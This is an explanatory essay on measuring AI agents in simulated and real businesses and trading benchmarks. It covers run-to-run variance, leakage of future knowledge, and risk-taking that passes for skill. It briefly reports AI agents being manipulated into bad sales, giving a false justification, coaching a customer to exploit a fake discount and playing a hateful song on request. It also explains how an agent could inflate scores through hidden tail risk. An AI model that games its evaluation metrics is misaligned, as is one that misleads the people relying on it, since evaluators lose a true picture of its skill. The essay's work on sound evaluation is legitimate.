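In *E-Commerce Bench*, Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026) put 18 models in charge of online stores for a simulated year, each starting with ¥100,000. Each model had five runs, and all 90 runs took place in the same world. Fixed rules decide what customers buy and what prices suppliers accept, so the same sequence of actions always earns the same amount. Fan and colleagues conclude that differences in outcome come entirely from the agents, not from chance.

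That removes the world's luck from the comparison, but the agents' own luck remains. Qwen3.7-Max's runs finished with as little as ¥6,290 and as much as ¥358,790. Ten of the 90 runs went bankrupt, including two of GPT-5.5's five. Those two failed on day 17, before receiving any revenue. GPT-5.5 averaged ¥702,000 across all five runs, but if the bankrupt runs ended near zero, the other three averaged about ¥1.17 million, so the overall average isn't typical of either group.

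Its 95% interval runs from below zero to about ¥1.56 million. Even the winner, GPT-5.6 Sol, which averaged ¥1.43 million, isn't significantly ahead of it (t = 2.2). The fact that none of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs went bankrupt is weak evidence that it is more reliable, because if two bankruptcies fell at random among the two models' ten runs, both would belong to the same model 44% of the time.

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 12 models a startup with $200,000 to run for a simulated year on each of three random seeds. Fourteen of the 36 runs went bankrupt. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $1.27 million, with $86 in model fees per run, and GLM-5 averaged $1.21 million, with $8 in fees. Opus made only $750,000 on one seed, so it averaged about $1.53 million on the other two. Its 95% interval therefore extends at least $1.1 million on each side of its average, which makes its $60,000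 lead negligible. Subtracting GLM-5's result from Opus's on each seed might give a narrower interval for the difference, if the same seeds were hard for both.

Neither E-Commerce Bench nor YC-Bench can separate the variance between worlds from the variance between a model's runs in the same world. E-Commerce Bench has only one world, so a model may do well there because its habits happen to suit that list of suppliers. YC-Bench runs each model once per seed, so a bad result might be due to the seed or to the model's own randomness. Running each model twice on each of several seeds would make it possible to estimate both variances.

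### When a few jobs carry most of the money

Paid-work tests have many tasks, but scoring by price can make them behave like much smaller tests. If job i pays wᵢ, the *effective sample size* is

n_eff = (Σwᵢ)² ÷ Σwᵢ²

The effective number of jobs is the number of equally paid jobs that would measure the agent's score as precisely as the actual jobs do, assuming the agent is equally likely to complete each job. If all the jobs pay the same, it equals the actual number of jobs.

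In a test with 95 jobs at $100 and five at $4,000, the prices add up to $29,500 and their squares add up to 80.95 million, so the effective sample size is 29,500² ÷ 80,950,000, or about 11. For an agent that completes half of all jobs, the standard error is 5 points for the share of jobs completed and 15 points for the share of money earned.

The Remote Labor Index has 240 freelance projects worth over $140,000 in total, with a mean price of about $600 and a median of $200. If the prices follow a lognormal distribution, as prices and incomes often do, weighting projects by price reduces the effective sample size to about 27, though the exact figure requires the individual prices. In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent completed six projects, or 2.5%. Even counting every project equally, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 1% to 5%. With so few successes, the dollar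 total depends heavily on which projects the agent completed.

SWE-Lancer has the same problem, since its largest task alone could change Claude 3.5 Sonnet's total by 8%.

Running the agent through the same jobs again reduces the noise from its own randomness. It can't correct for an unusual selection of expensive jobs, just as rerunning a backtest can't correct for an unusual month. The test needs a larger number of expensive jobs to fix that. Until it has them, the evaluator can report the share of jobs completed next to the share of money earned, and recalculate the total without the highest-paying job.

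### Real shops, one run each

Nobody can rerun a real shop from its first day. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The store lost money, partly because employees talked Claude into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. For a second phase, Anthropic upgraded the model and made other changes at the same time, so nobody could tell from a better result which change had helped.

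Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines in company offices, with total sales above $14,000. Each machine had its own location and customers, so these aren't seven repeat runs. Bottleneck Labs ran each of its seven models once. None earned any revenue, so their profits differed only because the agents spent different amounts. The agents spent about $2,800 on model fees and $360 on purchases.

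Andon Labs later opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, which its co-founder Lukas Petersson described in a 2026 talk on *Vending-Bench*. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about $6,000 before fixed costs while running the café, and the company replaced it with GPT-5.5, which seemed to do better. Petersson warned that this was not a fair comparison, because Gemini had managed the café during the unusual demand and press attention of its opening. A fairer test would assign the models to randomly chosen weeks and value the stock at each handover. This would compare the models over many weeks, though still in only one café.

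One run can still show that something is possible. Both agents advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired staff, so current models can do this, though we don't know how often they would succeed. A single run can also reveal a large, steady cost. From early March to late June, the San Francisco shop took in $17,194 and spent $15,744 on model fees. Luck with customers could not plausibly make a shop profitable if model fees take 92% of its revenue and it still has to pay for rent and stock.

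The record of a single run can also show reasoning errors that the profit figure doesn't show. GPT-5.5 defended the café's opening hours by saying that the café made no sales at other times, but it had never been open at other times. Gemini told a customer who claimed to have a 99% discount how to get a barista to apply it. An evaluator can test for each of these specific weaknesses again.

Andon Labs has tried copying a real business at a chosen moment, including the agent's whole history, and simulating what happens next. After Gemini, as a radio host, played a Nazi marching song that a listener had requested, the company replayed the request 25 times for each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 refused all 25 times, which puts the upper 95% bound on each model's rate of playing the song at 11%. All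 the trials start from one station's history, so the bound applies only to that situation. An evaluator could replay a shop's pricing decision in the same way, but simulated customers would then determine the profit.

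## Keeping knowledge of the future out of the test

Repeat runs of a backtest can all share the same error. The most damaging such error is *look-ahead*, where the agent acts on information from after the simulated date. The model's training data may cover the test period, or the data feed may supply prices or news too early. Either leak can make an unskilled agent look like an excellent trader.

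### How a model remembers the test period

Language models learn from text written after the events it describes. For example, a model may have been trained on an article from late 2020 about a stock that soared in July. If an evaluator then tests the model on a simulation of July 2020, the model may "predict" the rise because it has read about it.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measured this by giving Meta's Llama-3.3-70B a company's name and a date, but no news, and asking whether the share price went up or down that day. The model could also answer "unknown". Its stated *training cutoff*, the date its training data ends, is December 2023.

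One question was about Kodak on July 29, 2020, the day after the company announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients. The model assigned a 99.99% probability to "up". Across 2012 to 2023, it was at least 95% sure that it knew the direction on about 23% of the company-days tested. On 7,806 questions from 2024, after the cutoff, it was never 50% sure.

Remembering an outcome doesn't necessarily affect a forecast, so Gao and colleagues modelled the effect as

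Forecast = μ + γLε

Here μ is the best forecast from the news alone, and ε is the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted. L is how much of the outcome the model has memorized, and γ is how strongly it uses that memory. Both range from 0 to 1. If γL is 0.5, the forecast error is half what it would be without memory.

The test of whether γ is above zero used the model's ratings of 91,357 headlines as good, neutral or bad for a stock. When the model recalled nothing, each step up in the rating went with a next-day return 0.14 percentage points higher. When recall was certain, the return was 0.30 points higher. Some of this difference could have another cause, because news may move prices more on heavily reported days. The ratings still predicted returns in 2024, so memory doesn't fully explain their predictive power.

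### What memory is worth in profit

In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested five published trading agents on periods before and after the knowledge cutoff of GPT-4o, the model the agents used. Each agent traded Nasdaq-100 stocks for six months in 2021 and six months in 2024. The market gained about 13% to 14% in each period, but the agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the later period and their total returns were 50% to 72% lower.

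The result is in the direction that memory would produce, but its size is uncertain. A Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4, so the difference between two such periods has a standard error of about 2. A fall in a single agent's ratio would have to be about 4 to be statistically significant. The agreement among the agents adds only limited evidence, because they all used the same model and were tested over the same two periods.

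*Profit Mirage* provides more direct evidence that models remember past markets. GPT-4o and two other models answered 2,000 questions about prices and market events from January 2022 to June 2023. Average scores ranged from 85% on individual prices to 93% on how stocks reacted to events. Price answers received full marks if they were within 1% of the actual price.

Yet an agent that remembers a period may still fail to profit from it. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a backtesting system called FINSABER and used it to rerun two agents, FinMem and FinAgent, in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* FinMem's developers had reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.68 on Tesla shares over six months. The FinMem rerun over the same dates gave 0.40 with GPT-4o and 0.93 with a smaller version of GPT-4o.

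FINSABER then extended the test to 2004–2024 and over 100 stocks, including companies that later left the stock exchange. Holding five stocks picked at random for each period had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.32, compared with 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem. Neither agent had a significant alpha in further tests that picked stocks in other ways. The models' training data probably covered most of those years, which should have helped the agents.

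A leaky backtest is therefore better evidence of a lack of skill than of skill. Losing money despite a chance to remember the outcomes counts against an agent, but if the agent makes money, the evaluator still has to rule out memory as the reason.

Wang also found that models can have memorized a period without using that memory in their forecasts. Given no data, GPT-5.6 Luna guessed how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022. The rank correlation between its guesses and the actual moves was 0.69, compared with 0.25 for windows after its cutoff. But when Wang gave it market data and asked for forecasts, adding the companies' names did not improve them. A different prompt or task might still lead the model to use what it memorized.

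### Telling the model to forget

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to act as if today were the simulated date. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, using 2,226 facts about US economic data, share prices and interest rates. On questions that GPT-5 couldn't answer by repeating last month's figure, it still chose the correct value 76% of the time, compared with about 27% for guessing.

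GPT-5 labeled only 38% of the facts as known, yet it correctly answered 61% of those it labeled as unknown. When the researchers told it to answer as of a past date, the share of outcomes it labeled as already known fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy barely changed. The instruction did not stop the model from using its memory of the outcomes.

Reading the model's explanations has a similar weakness. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) splits each explanation into separate claims and estimates how much the claims containing later knowledge contributed to the prediction. This can reveal a leak that appears in the explanation, but not one that affects the prediction without being mentioned.

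### Testing after the cutoff

Testing a model only on dates after its training cutoff keeps the outcomes out of its training data, if the stated cutoff is correct. Qian and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance for dates after mid-2021, over two years before its stated cutoff. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) found that models' knowledge stopped as much as eight months before their stated cutoffs.

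Those gaps make the stated cutoff a cautious start date for the test. Starting at the earlier measured date is riskier because a model that can't recall an inflation figure may still recall a famous price jump. If the developer gives no cutoff, the evaluator can start after the model's release. The evaluator should also record the exact model version, because a company may update a model without changing its name.

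In *TEMPO* (2026), two models predicted stocks correctly only 48% to 50% of the time on questions whose answers appeared after both models' cutoffs.

### Hiding names and dates

An evaluator can use older data by disguising it. In Wang's "blind" runs, stocks had labels such as S01, days had numbers instead of dates, and all prices started at 100. The software also masked the names of companies, famous executives and products in the headlines. Across 43 pairs of runs, the runs with real names returned 1.3 points more on average and had a beta 0.21 higher. The names mainly led the agents to hold more stock.

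Prices can still reveal the period, since few markets have fallen as fast as US shares did in early 2020. Jia therefore shows the model the disguised data and asks it to name the month. He also puts false dates on real economic data to see whether the model's predictions follow the data or the date. In all six models from 2026, a false date shifted the predictions towards what happened around that date. Auditing a mid-priced commercial model this way cost $19 to $30.

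Disguising the data also hides facts that an investor may legitimately know, such as that a company depends on one customer or has an unreliable boss. A blind agent can't use these facts, so its score may understate what it could earn.

### Models trained only on the past

Some researchers train *point-in-time* models, which read only text from before a chosen date, but it is hard to make them capable enough. Qian and colleagues tested three families of small point-in-time models and found accuracy near chance both before and after their cutoffs. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) reports better results from a family that includes a much larger model. Ordinary models' alpha declined in later periods, while the point-in-time models generalised better as they got larger. Even so, a backtest of a point-in-time model measures that model's skill and provides little evidence about the commercial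 model that someone plans to use.

It is also hard to prove that the training text contains nothing from after the cutoff, because one misdated page or modern footnote can reveal what happened next. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests historical models on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The models mostly showed no knowledge of events after their cutoffs, but a model may fail to recall an event that was in its training text.

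If the only test data available comes from years the model remembers, the evaluator can try to subtract the part of the return that came from memory. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) builds a currency portfolio entirely from the model's memory of past returns and uses it as a control. In an alpha regression, such a portfolio would act as another factor. This control can't remove the benefit of vaguer memories, for example that technology companies did well in a given year.

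Published trading tests rarely use any reliable remedy, according to Zhang (2026), in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*.

### A headline five minutes after the close

The data feed can leak the future even if the model has memorized none of it. Wang's example is a simple trading rule with no language model. It buys a stock for a day after a headline that the company beat forecasts or raised its outlook. After a miss or a cut, it sells the stock short, betting that the price will fall.

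Many backtests match headlines to prices by calendar date. This pairs a 4:05 p.m. headline with that day's 4:00 p.m. closing price, so the simulated trader buys at a price set before the news was published.

With this matching, the rule earned an average of 32.0 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per trade over 444 trades in 2026. When Wang instead released each headline at its publication time and traded at the next market opening, the same rule lost an average of 6.7 basis points per trade over 458 trades. With $10,000 in every trade, the rule would have gained about $14,200 in the first test and lost about $3,100 in the second.

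The 178 headlines published after the close explain the gap. Trading on them earned 103.0 basis points per trade when they were matched by date and lost 8.3 when they were matched by time.

Filling orders at a later price gives some protection if the news filter fails. Wang let two AI agents see each evening's headlines before making that day's decision, but still filled their orders the next morning. The agents' returns did not improve, because the opening price already reflected the news.

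Other data can leak as well. Governments revise economic statistics, so a backtest should use the figures first published. An agent with web search can find pages written after the simulated date. *WorldReasoner* (2026) fixes the collection of evidence in advance and hides whatever was not available on the simulated date. A page updated later may still carry its old date, so the collection should hold copies saved at the time.

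### Replacing the future with random data

Wang's software can test a data feed for leaks without calling the model again. It picks a cutoff day, replaces every later price and headline with random ones, and replays the agent's recorded decisions. If this changes anything the agent saw up to the cutoff, later information was reaching the agent.

To test this check, Wang planted four kinds of leak in each of twelve recorded runs, making 48 cases. The leaks included matching news by date, showing the next day's return and getting the time zone wrong. The check missed 12 of the 48 when the cut days were at fixed points in the period. The agents made decisions only every fifth day, and a leak lasting one evening shows up only if the cut falls on a decision day. After Wang moved the cuts to decision days, the check found all 48 and raised no false alarms.

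The check can't detect whether the model remembers later events from its training data, because the check doesn't change that data. It also can't detect a headline that the news supplier stored with the wrong timestamp.

### Why statistics cannot repair a leak

Gencay (2026) shows in *What survives honest evaluation?* that even a strict test for luck does not reject a result that relies on leaked knowledge of the future. Gencay deliberately gave a trading strategy the next day's returns on large US stocks. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in 2017–2021, the period used for designing strategies, and 51.5 in 2022–2025, the period held back for a final test.

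Gencay then applied the *Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, a version of the Probabilistic Sharpe Ratio whose threshold rises with the number of strategies tried. The leaky strategy scored 1.00, above the usual pass mark of 0.95.

Corrections for luck account for the chance that an average profit is noise. They don't remove profit from leaked knowledge of the future, because that profit recurs for as long as the leak does, including in the held-back data. More data therefore makes the result look more certain. For example, if a leak adds 0.1% a day to an unskilled agent's return and its volatility is 1% a day, the agent's yearly Sharpe ratio is about 1.6, and the expected t-statistic is 3.2 after four years and 5.0 after ten.

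A Sharpe ratio of 35 would make any investor suspicious, but a ratio of 1.6 looks like the work of a good fund manager. If knowledge of the future produced the 1.6, the evaluator has to find the leak by examining the data feed and the model's memory.

Gencay's system lets the agent build strategies only from an approved list of calculations, none of which uses later data. This stops later data from reaching the agent through the data feed, but the model may still have learned in training which kinds of strategy did well in the test years.

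### Long and suspect, or short and clean

Live tests avoid both leaks, and so do backtests after the cutoff if the data feed is sound, but both cover short periods. Claude Haiku 5.5 has a cutoff of June 2026, so Wang's data, which end on November 11, include only about four and a half months that can't be in its training data. A test of that length has 80% power only if the true Sharpe ratio is at least about 4.6. A 20-year backtest could detect a ratio of 0.63 with the same power, but the model may have memorized data from nearly all of those years.

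Comparing profits before and after the cutoff rarely shows whether a model's memory inflated its results. With ten years before and one year after, the difference between the two Sharpe ratios has a standard error of about 1.05, so even a leak that raised the ratio by 1 would usually go unnoticed. A memory quiz is much more sensitive. With 1,000 independent up-or-down questions, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so a model that is right 55% of the time is clearly doing better than guessing. The quiz can identify which years to distrust, though it doesn't measure how much the memory adds to profit.

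The problem is worse when ranking models of different ages. On a fixed stretch of past data, a newer model's training data often covers more of the test period than an older model's, and the newer model may rank higher for that reason alone. A fair comparison has to start after the latest training cutoff among the models, so each newer model added shortens the usable test period.

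## Preventing risk-taking from passing as skill

Even without leaked information, an unskilled agent can make a large profit by taking large risks. For example, an agent that starts with $100,000 and makes only fair bets, without borrowing, can have up to a 10% chance of reaching Suleyman's target of $1 million.

### A one-in-ten chance at $1 million

Suppose an agent with $100,000 makes only fair bets, which neither gain nor lose money on average, and can't lose more than it has. Whatever betting plan it follows, its expected final sum is $100,000. If it has a probability p of finishing with at least $1 million, those outcomes alone add at least p × $1,000,000 to the expected sum, and the other outcomes can't subtract from it. Therefore

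p × $1,000,000 ≤ $100,000, so p ≤ 10%

The limit also holds for an agent that quits as soon as it reaches $1 million, since quitting at a target is itself a betting plan. The same limit lets an evaluator watch a betting agent continuously, and *Propose, Don't Judge* (2026) applies it to investment signals that language models suggest.

An agent can reach the full 10% without skill by staking everything on an outcome that has a 10% chance and pays ten times the stake. Even-money coin flips work just as well. The agent stakes everything until it has $800,000, then stakes only the $200,000 it still needs to reach $1 million. If it loses that flip, it stakes $400,000 of its remaining $600,000, and so on until it has $1 million or nothing.

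When a bookmaker takes a margin, a bettor trying to multiply their money by ten is more likely to succeed with a single bet than with a series of smaller steps. With KellyBench's margin of 5.3% at all odds, a single tenfold bet succeeds 9.5% of the time. Three equal steps, each multiplying the money by 2.15, succeed 8.6% of the time, and ten smaller equal steps succeed 6.0% of the time.

Several attempts make a lucky success likely. If seven unskilled agents each take the 10% gamble independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. If each instead bets on a different outcome of the same event, which has ten equally likely outcomes, the chance is 70%. Even one success in one attempt doesn't meet the usual 5% standard, because an unskilled agent has a 10% chance of it. The agent would have to reach $2 million to meet that standard.

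A similar limit applies to a retail business, even though it isn't a fair game. If an owner without skill would finish with $120,000 on average, the chance of reaching $1 million is at most 12%, or 7% if the average is $70,000. Credit can raise the limit considerably. Suppose suppliers lend the agent $400,000 and absorb the loss if it fails. The agent can then gamble with $500,000 and needs $1.4 million to repay them and keep $1 million. Its chance in a fair game is 500,000/1,400,000, or 36%.

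In practice, an unskilled shopkeeper would probably do much worse than these limits, because no wholesaler offers a fair tenfold bet and customer demand is limited. Suleyman's original test also required real retail work, which an evaluator can inspect, but the looser 2026 version does not.

### Leverage and the race for first place

Leverage means borrowing to hold a larger position. An agent that doubles its position this way doubles both its excess return and its volatility, so its Sharpe ratio stays the same. For the market in the earlier example, the ratio goes from 6/16 to 12/32, which is still 0.375. But the leveraged agent makes far more money in a rising market, which matters in tests that allow leverage, such as Alpha Arena.

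Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002) point out in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* that a manager with a positive alpha can make it as large as desired by borrowing. Tripling a position turns an alpha of 1% into 3%, but the standard error also triples, so the t-statistic doesn't change. If agents can borrow, the evaluator should compare t-statistics or Sharpe ratios rather than raw alphas.

Contests that reward only first place give even skilled agents a reason to gamble. Suppose nine unskilled agents each have an expected return of zero and a volatility of 20% over the contest. A tenth agent is skilled, with an expected return of 5% and a volatility of 5%. It comes first only about 2% of the time, compared with 10% if the winner were picked at random. Without becoming more skilled, it can borrow to quadruple its positions, which raises its expected return and volatility to 20% each and its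 chance of winning to about 34%.

Economists have looked for this behavior among fund managers. In 1996 Keith Brown, W. V. Harlow and Laura Starks found that mutual funds trailing at mid-year increased their volatility more than the leaders did. Judith Chevalier and Glenn Ellison reported in 1997 that investors rush into the best-performing funds but are slower to leave bad ones, and that funds adjusted their risk late in the year as the resulting incentive would predict. In 2001 Jeffrey Busse repeated the mid-year test with daily instead of monthly returns, and the effect disappeared. Human managers clearly have an incentive to adjust their risk, but it is unclear how strongly they respond to it.

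### Small wins and a rare disaster

A tenfold gamble usually fails at once, but an agent can also arrange its bets so that they usually succeed. Suppose a bet returns 11.1% with 90% probability and otherwise loses everything, which makes it fair because 0.9 × 1.111 = 1. If 100 agents each start with $100,000 and put their whole balance into this bet once a year, about 59 of them will have perfect records after five years, since 0.9⁵ = 0.59. Each of the 59 will have about $169,000. Together they will hold about $10 million, the same amount all 100 started with, so the group as a whole will have earned nothing. But anyone who looks only at the survivors will see 59 agents that earned 11% a year without a loss.

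Foster and Young (2007) showed in *The Hedge Fund Game* how a manager could build this bet from ordinary financial contracts. In their example, the manager starts with $100 million and sells contracts that pay out if an event with a 10% chance happens, such as an unusually large rise in share prices. The sale brings in about $11 million, and the manager puts the combined $111 million in Treasury bills paying 4%. In nine years out of ten, the contracts expire worthless and the fund gains 15.5%. In the tenth, the buyers collect $111 million and about $4.5 million of interest remains. With typical hedge fund fees, the manager can expect to earn over $19 million in five years.

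Foster and Young also proved that an unskilled manager who can sell such contracts can produce any record that multiplies money by x relative to an index, with probability 1/x. The manager has a 50% chance of doubling the index's result, regardless of how many years it is spread over. Smaller leads are almost certain, and an unskilled agent with access to these contracts could match the best model's 2.1-point lead in StockBench about 98% of the time. *A probability-free and continuous-time explanation of the equity premium and CAPM* (2016) describes the opposite gamble, a "reckless" strategy that can beat an index 20-fold if an event with a 5% chance happens but loses everything if it doesn't.

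On prediction markets, risk-taking can look like skill even without complicated contracts. If prices are fair, buying contracts at 95 cents earns 5.3% in 95% of cases and loses the whole stake in the other 5%.

The usual t-statistic offers little protection. Foster, Stine and Young (2011), in *A Markov Test for Alpha*, built an artificial fund that holds the S&P 500 and adds 2% every six months, at the cost of a 2% chance of losing everything each time. In the sample they tested, the fund had not yet crashed, and its alpha had a t-statistic of 17. They propose a stricter test based on the fair-game limit:

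1. Subtract the safe rate from the returns of the agent and the market.
2. Estimate the agent's beta, and subtract beta times the market's excess return.
3. Compound what remains over the whole test.
4. Reject "no alpha" at the 5% level only if the result is at least 20 times the starting sum.

Growth by a factor of x gives a p-value of 1/x, because an agent without alpha has at most a 1/x chance of doing as well. The artificial fund failed with a p-value of 0.14. Shares in Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, passed with a p-value of 0.013.

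The evaluator must fix the end date in advance and ignore earlier peaks. Foster and colleagues describe a fund that holds the market with twofold leverage from 1926 to mid-1968 and then bets against it with the same leverage until 2010. Its beta over the whole period is about zero, so step 2 subtracts almost nothing. By 1968 the fund has grown 226-fold, which would look like strong evidence of alpha, although it has only held a leveraged index.

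The compound test suits long records, because few AI agents will grow money 20-fold in a few weeks. In a short test, evaluators learn more from what the agent holds. In *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, Foster and Young (2010) found that delaying managers' bonuses, or taking them back after losses, doesn't stop this kind of gaming unless investors can see the managers' positions and strategies.

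### Raising the Sharpe ratio without skill

The Sharpe ratio corrects for leverage, but other strategies that require no skill can inflate it. It counts unusually high returns as risk, so an agent can raise it by selling its claim to those returns. Goetzmann and colleagues calculate the effect for an index with an expected return of about 15% and a volatility of 15%, when the safe rate is 5%. Holding the index gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.631. Also selling call options, which give the buyer most of the gains beyond about 1%, raises the ratio to 0.731. Selling put options as well, which pay the buyer when the index falls by more than 12%, raises it to 0.743.

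The opposite error also occurs. In the same study, an imaginary analyst always knows which half of the companies in each industry will do better over the next year. From 1981 to 1999, that analyst would have had a Sharpe ratio of only 4.26, because the gains varied so much from year to year.

An agent can also inflate its Sharpe ratio by changing its risk partway through a test. After a bad start, it can raise its expected ratio by increasing its leverage. After a lucky start, it can move into safe assets and keep the gain with little further volatility, as Rácz (2019) explains in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*. Reporting losses gradually, for instance by leaving the value of unsold goods unchanged until they sell, also makes returns look smoother. Alpha can be manipulated too, and *Performance maximization* (2011) derives a strategy that raises it by holding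 an index and selling options on that index.

Combining several measures doesn't necessarily help. *TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores cryptocurrency trading by total return (35%), Sharpe ratio (30%), share of winning trades (20%) and the largest fall from a peak (15%). An agent that usually makes small gains but occasionally loses everything does well on the last three until that loss happens. Trading very little can also look like a strength. Seven of the 12 models in the main results scored almost the same whether or not the researchers planted false price signals, probably because those models barely traded.

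### A measure that is harder to manipulate

In 2007 William Goetzmann, Jonathan Ingersoll, Matthew Spiegel and Ivo Welch proposed a *manipulation-proof performance measure*:

Θ = 1/((1 − A)Δt) × ln[(1/n) Σ ((1 + Rₜ)/(1 + Fₜ))^(1−A)]

Here Rₜ is the agent's return in period t, Fₜ is the safe rate, n is the number of periods and Δt is the length of each period in years. The investor's aversion to risk, A, is usually between 2 and 4. Θ is the guaranteed yearly return above the safe rate that such an investor would consider as good as the agent's record.

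Suppose A is 3, the safe rate is zero, and an agent gains 2% in each of five years and 22% in each of five others. Raising 1.02 and 1.22 to the power −2 gives 0.961 and 0.672, which average 0.817. The natural logarithm of that average is −0.203, and dividing it by −2 gives a score of 10.1%. The next table compares this agent with others.

| Ten yearly returns | Average | Volatility | Sharpe ratio | Θ |
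|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five of 2%, five of 22% | 12% | 10% | 1.20 | 10.1% |
| Five of 2%, five of 12% | 7% | 5% | 1.40 | 6.4% |
| Nine of 10%, one of −10% | 8% | 6% | 1.33 | 7.1% |
| Ten of 10% | 10% | 0% | Infinite | 9.5% |
| Nine of 10%, one of −90% | 0% | 30% | 0 | −119% |

The second agent's returns are the same as the first's, except that it makes ten points less profit in each good year. Its Θ is correctly lower, but its Sharpe ratio is higher.

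Beyond some point, extra leverage also lowers Θ. If the market has an excess return of 6% and a volatility of 16%, holding it gives a Θ of about 2.2%. Borrowing to hold twice as much lowers Θ to about −3.4%.

Despite its name, the manipulation-proof measure Θ can miss risks that haven't yet caused losses, because, like the Probabilistic Sharpe Ratio, it uses only past returns. The last two rows could belong to the same strategy, with and without its disaster in the sample. Before the disaster, its Θ is 9.5%, better than two of the other agents' scores.

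Rácz describes a warning sign for suspiciously smooth records, the *doubt ratio*, which is approximately

1 + 2 × (average excess return ÷ variance)

The market in the example has a doubt ratio of about 5.7. In a study of 1,710 hedge funds, 34 had ratios significantly above 150, and other statistical checks also flagged 27 of those. A high ratio is a reason to look at the agent's positions, but it doesn't prove manipulation, because a skilled agent that moves half its money into cash doubles the second term without hiding anything.

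### KellyBench and growth-optimal betting

Football betting shows how much harm poor control of risk can do. In 1956 John Kelly worked out how much to bet in order to make money grow as fast as possible in the long run. If a winning bet earns b times the stake and has probability p, the best fraction of one's money to stake is

f = (bp − (1 − p))/b

For an even-money bet with a 55% chance of winning, f is 0.55 − 0.45, or 10%. The next table shows what happens to £100 after 100 such bets.

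| Stake, as a share of current money | Average final sum | Typical (median) final sum |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | £165 | £146 |
| 10% | £270 | £165 |
| 20% | £724 | £99 |
| 30% | £1,922 | £20 |

Larger stakes keep raising the average result because a few lucky bettors become extremely rich. The typical bettor does best staking 10%, and at 30% loses most of their money despite having an edge.

Many professionals stake only part of the Kelly amount because they may have misjudged their chances. Half the Kelly stake gives about three-quarters of the growth. If the true chance of winning in the example is 52% instead of 55%, the best stake is 4%, and a bettor who keeps staking 10% will slowly lose money.

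By the same reasoning, leverage increases growth only up to a point. Growth is highest when leverage equals the average excess return divided by the variance, which for the example market is 0.06/0.0256, or 2.3. Above twice that level, a fund's value tends towards zero. *Fractional Growth Portfolio Investment* (2021) uses this relationship to separate skill from risk-taking in a fund's published returns. Dividing the fund's volatility by its Sharpe ratio shows roughly what fraction of the growth-optimal leverage it uses. The returns of Medallion, a famously successful hedge fund, fit a Sharpe ratio of about 2.7 and only 7% of the growth-optimal leverage, so they are hard to explain by recklessness unless the fund ran a risk of disaster that its record doesn't show.

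KellyBench scores an agent by the change in the logarithm of its money after each matchday, which Kelly's rule maximises on average. This is also what Θ measures as A approaches 1, apart from the safe rate. The agent can bet on the result of each match or on whether it will have more than 2.5 goals. Grady and colleagues tested five models from early 2026, five times each:

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run |
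|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

Six of the 25 runs lost everything. Gemini's best run was almost as good as GPT-5.4's, but its other four runs lost 91% on average.

Nearly every model discussed Kelly's rule, yet nine runs used no principled method to choose their stakes, and seven contained code for the rule that the agent never used when betting. In one Kimi run, the agent wrote the formula correctly but ended by accidentally betting 98% of its remaining money on Burnley against Luton. In one GPT-5.4 run, the agent concluded that it had no edge and switched to penny bets, which was sensible because the Kelly stake without an edge is zero.

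Poor forecasts were the more basic problem. On the bets they placed, all five models gave probabilities that were less accurate on average than those implied by the bookmakers' odds. The models with the least accurate forecasts also lost the most. Comparing forecasts with the odds helps an evaluator separate a lack of forecasting skill from badly chosen stakes. Missing information is unlikely to explain the poor forecasts, because the season had finished before the models' training cutoffs and GPT-5.4 even recalled the score of one match.

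A human specialist who spent a week building a model gained 5.1%, but made only 39 bets, and the specialist's own model estimated a 38% chance of losing money. When Grady and colleagues resampled Claude's daily results, about a third of the simulated seasons ended in profit. One profitable season is therefore weak evidence of skill, whether the bettor is a person or an AI model.

Betting experts also helped design a 52-point score for the quality of each strategy, including how it set stakes. About 8% of runs that scored 11 to 18 points went bankrupt, compared with about 55% of those that scored 5 or less. Claude lost an average of only 0.7% in three new runs with the scoring guide, but three runs are too few to tell how much of the improvement was luck.

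### Limits, stress scenarios and scores

The simplest protection is a limit on how much the agent can stake. If an unskilled agent may bet at most 5% of its money at even odds, it has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of growing its money tenfold over a season of 120 bets. A skilled bettor whose Kelly stake is 10% would still get about three-quarters of the best possible growth. But a 5% limit protects much less against bets that pay hundreds of times the stake, so the rules should also limit how much a bet can win. For agents that sell options, the stake limit should apply to the largest possible loss, because selling an option costs nothing at first. Bets that depend on the same event should count as one bet.

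Stress scenarios can reveal disasters that haven't happened yet. At regular intervals, the evaluator calculates what the agent's current holdings would be worth after a 30% fall in shares, a 30% rise, or the collapse of the largest holding. The rise matters because Foster and Young's hypothetical manager fails when shares go up. If the agent runs a shop, a scenario might remove the main supplier or make the best-selling product worthless.

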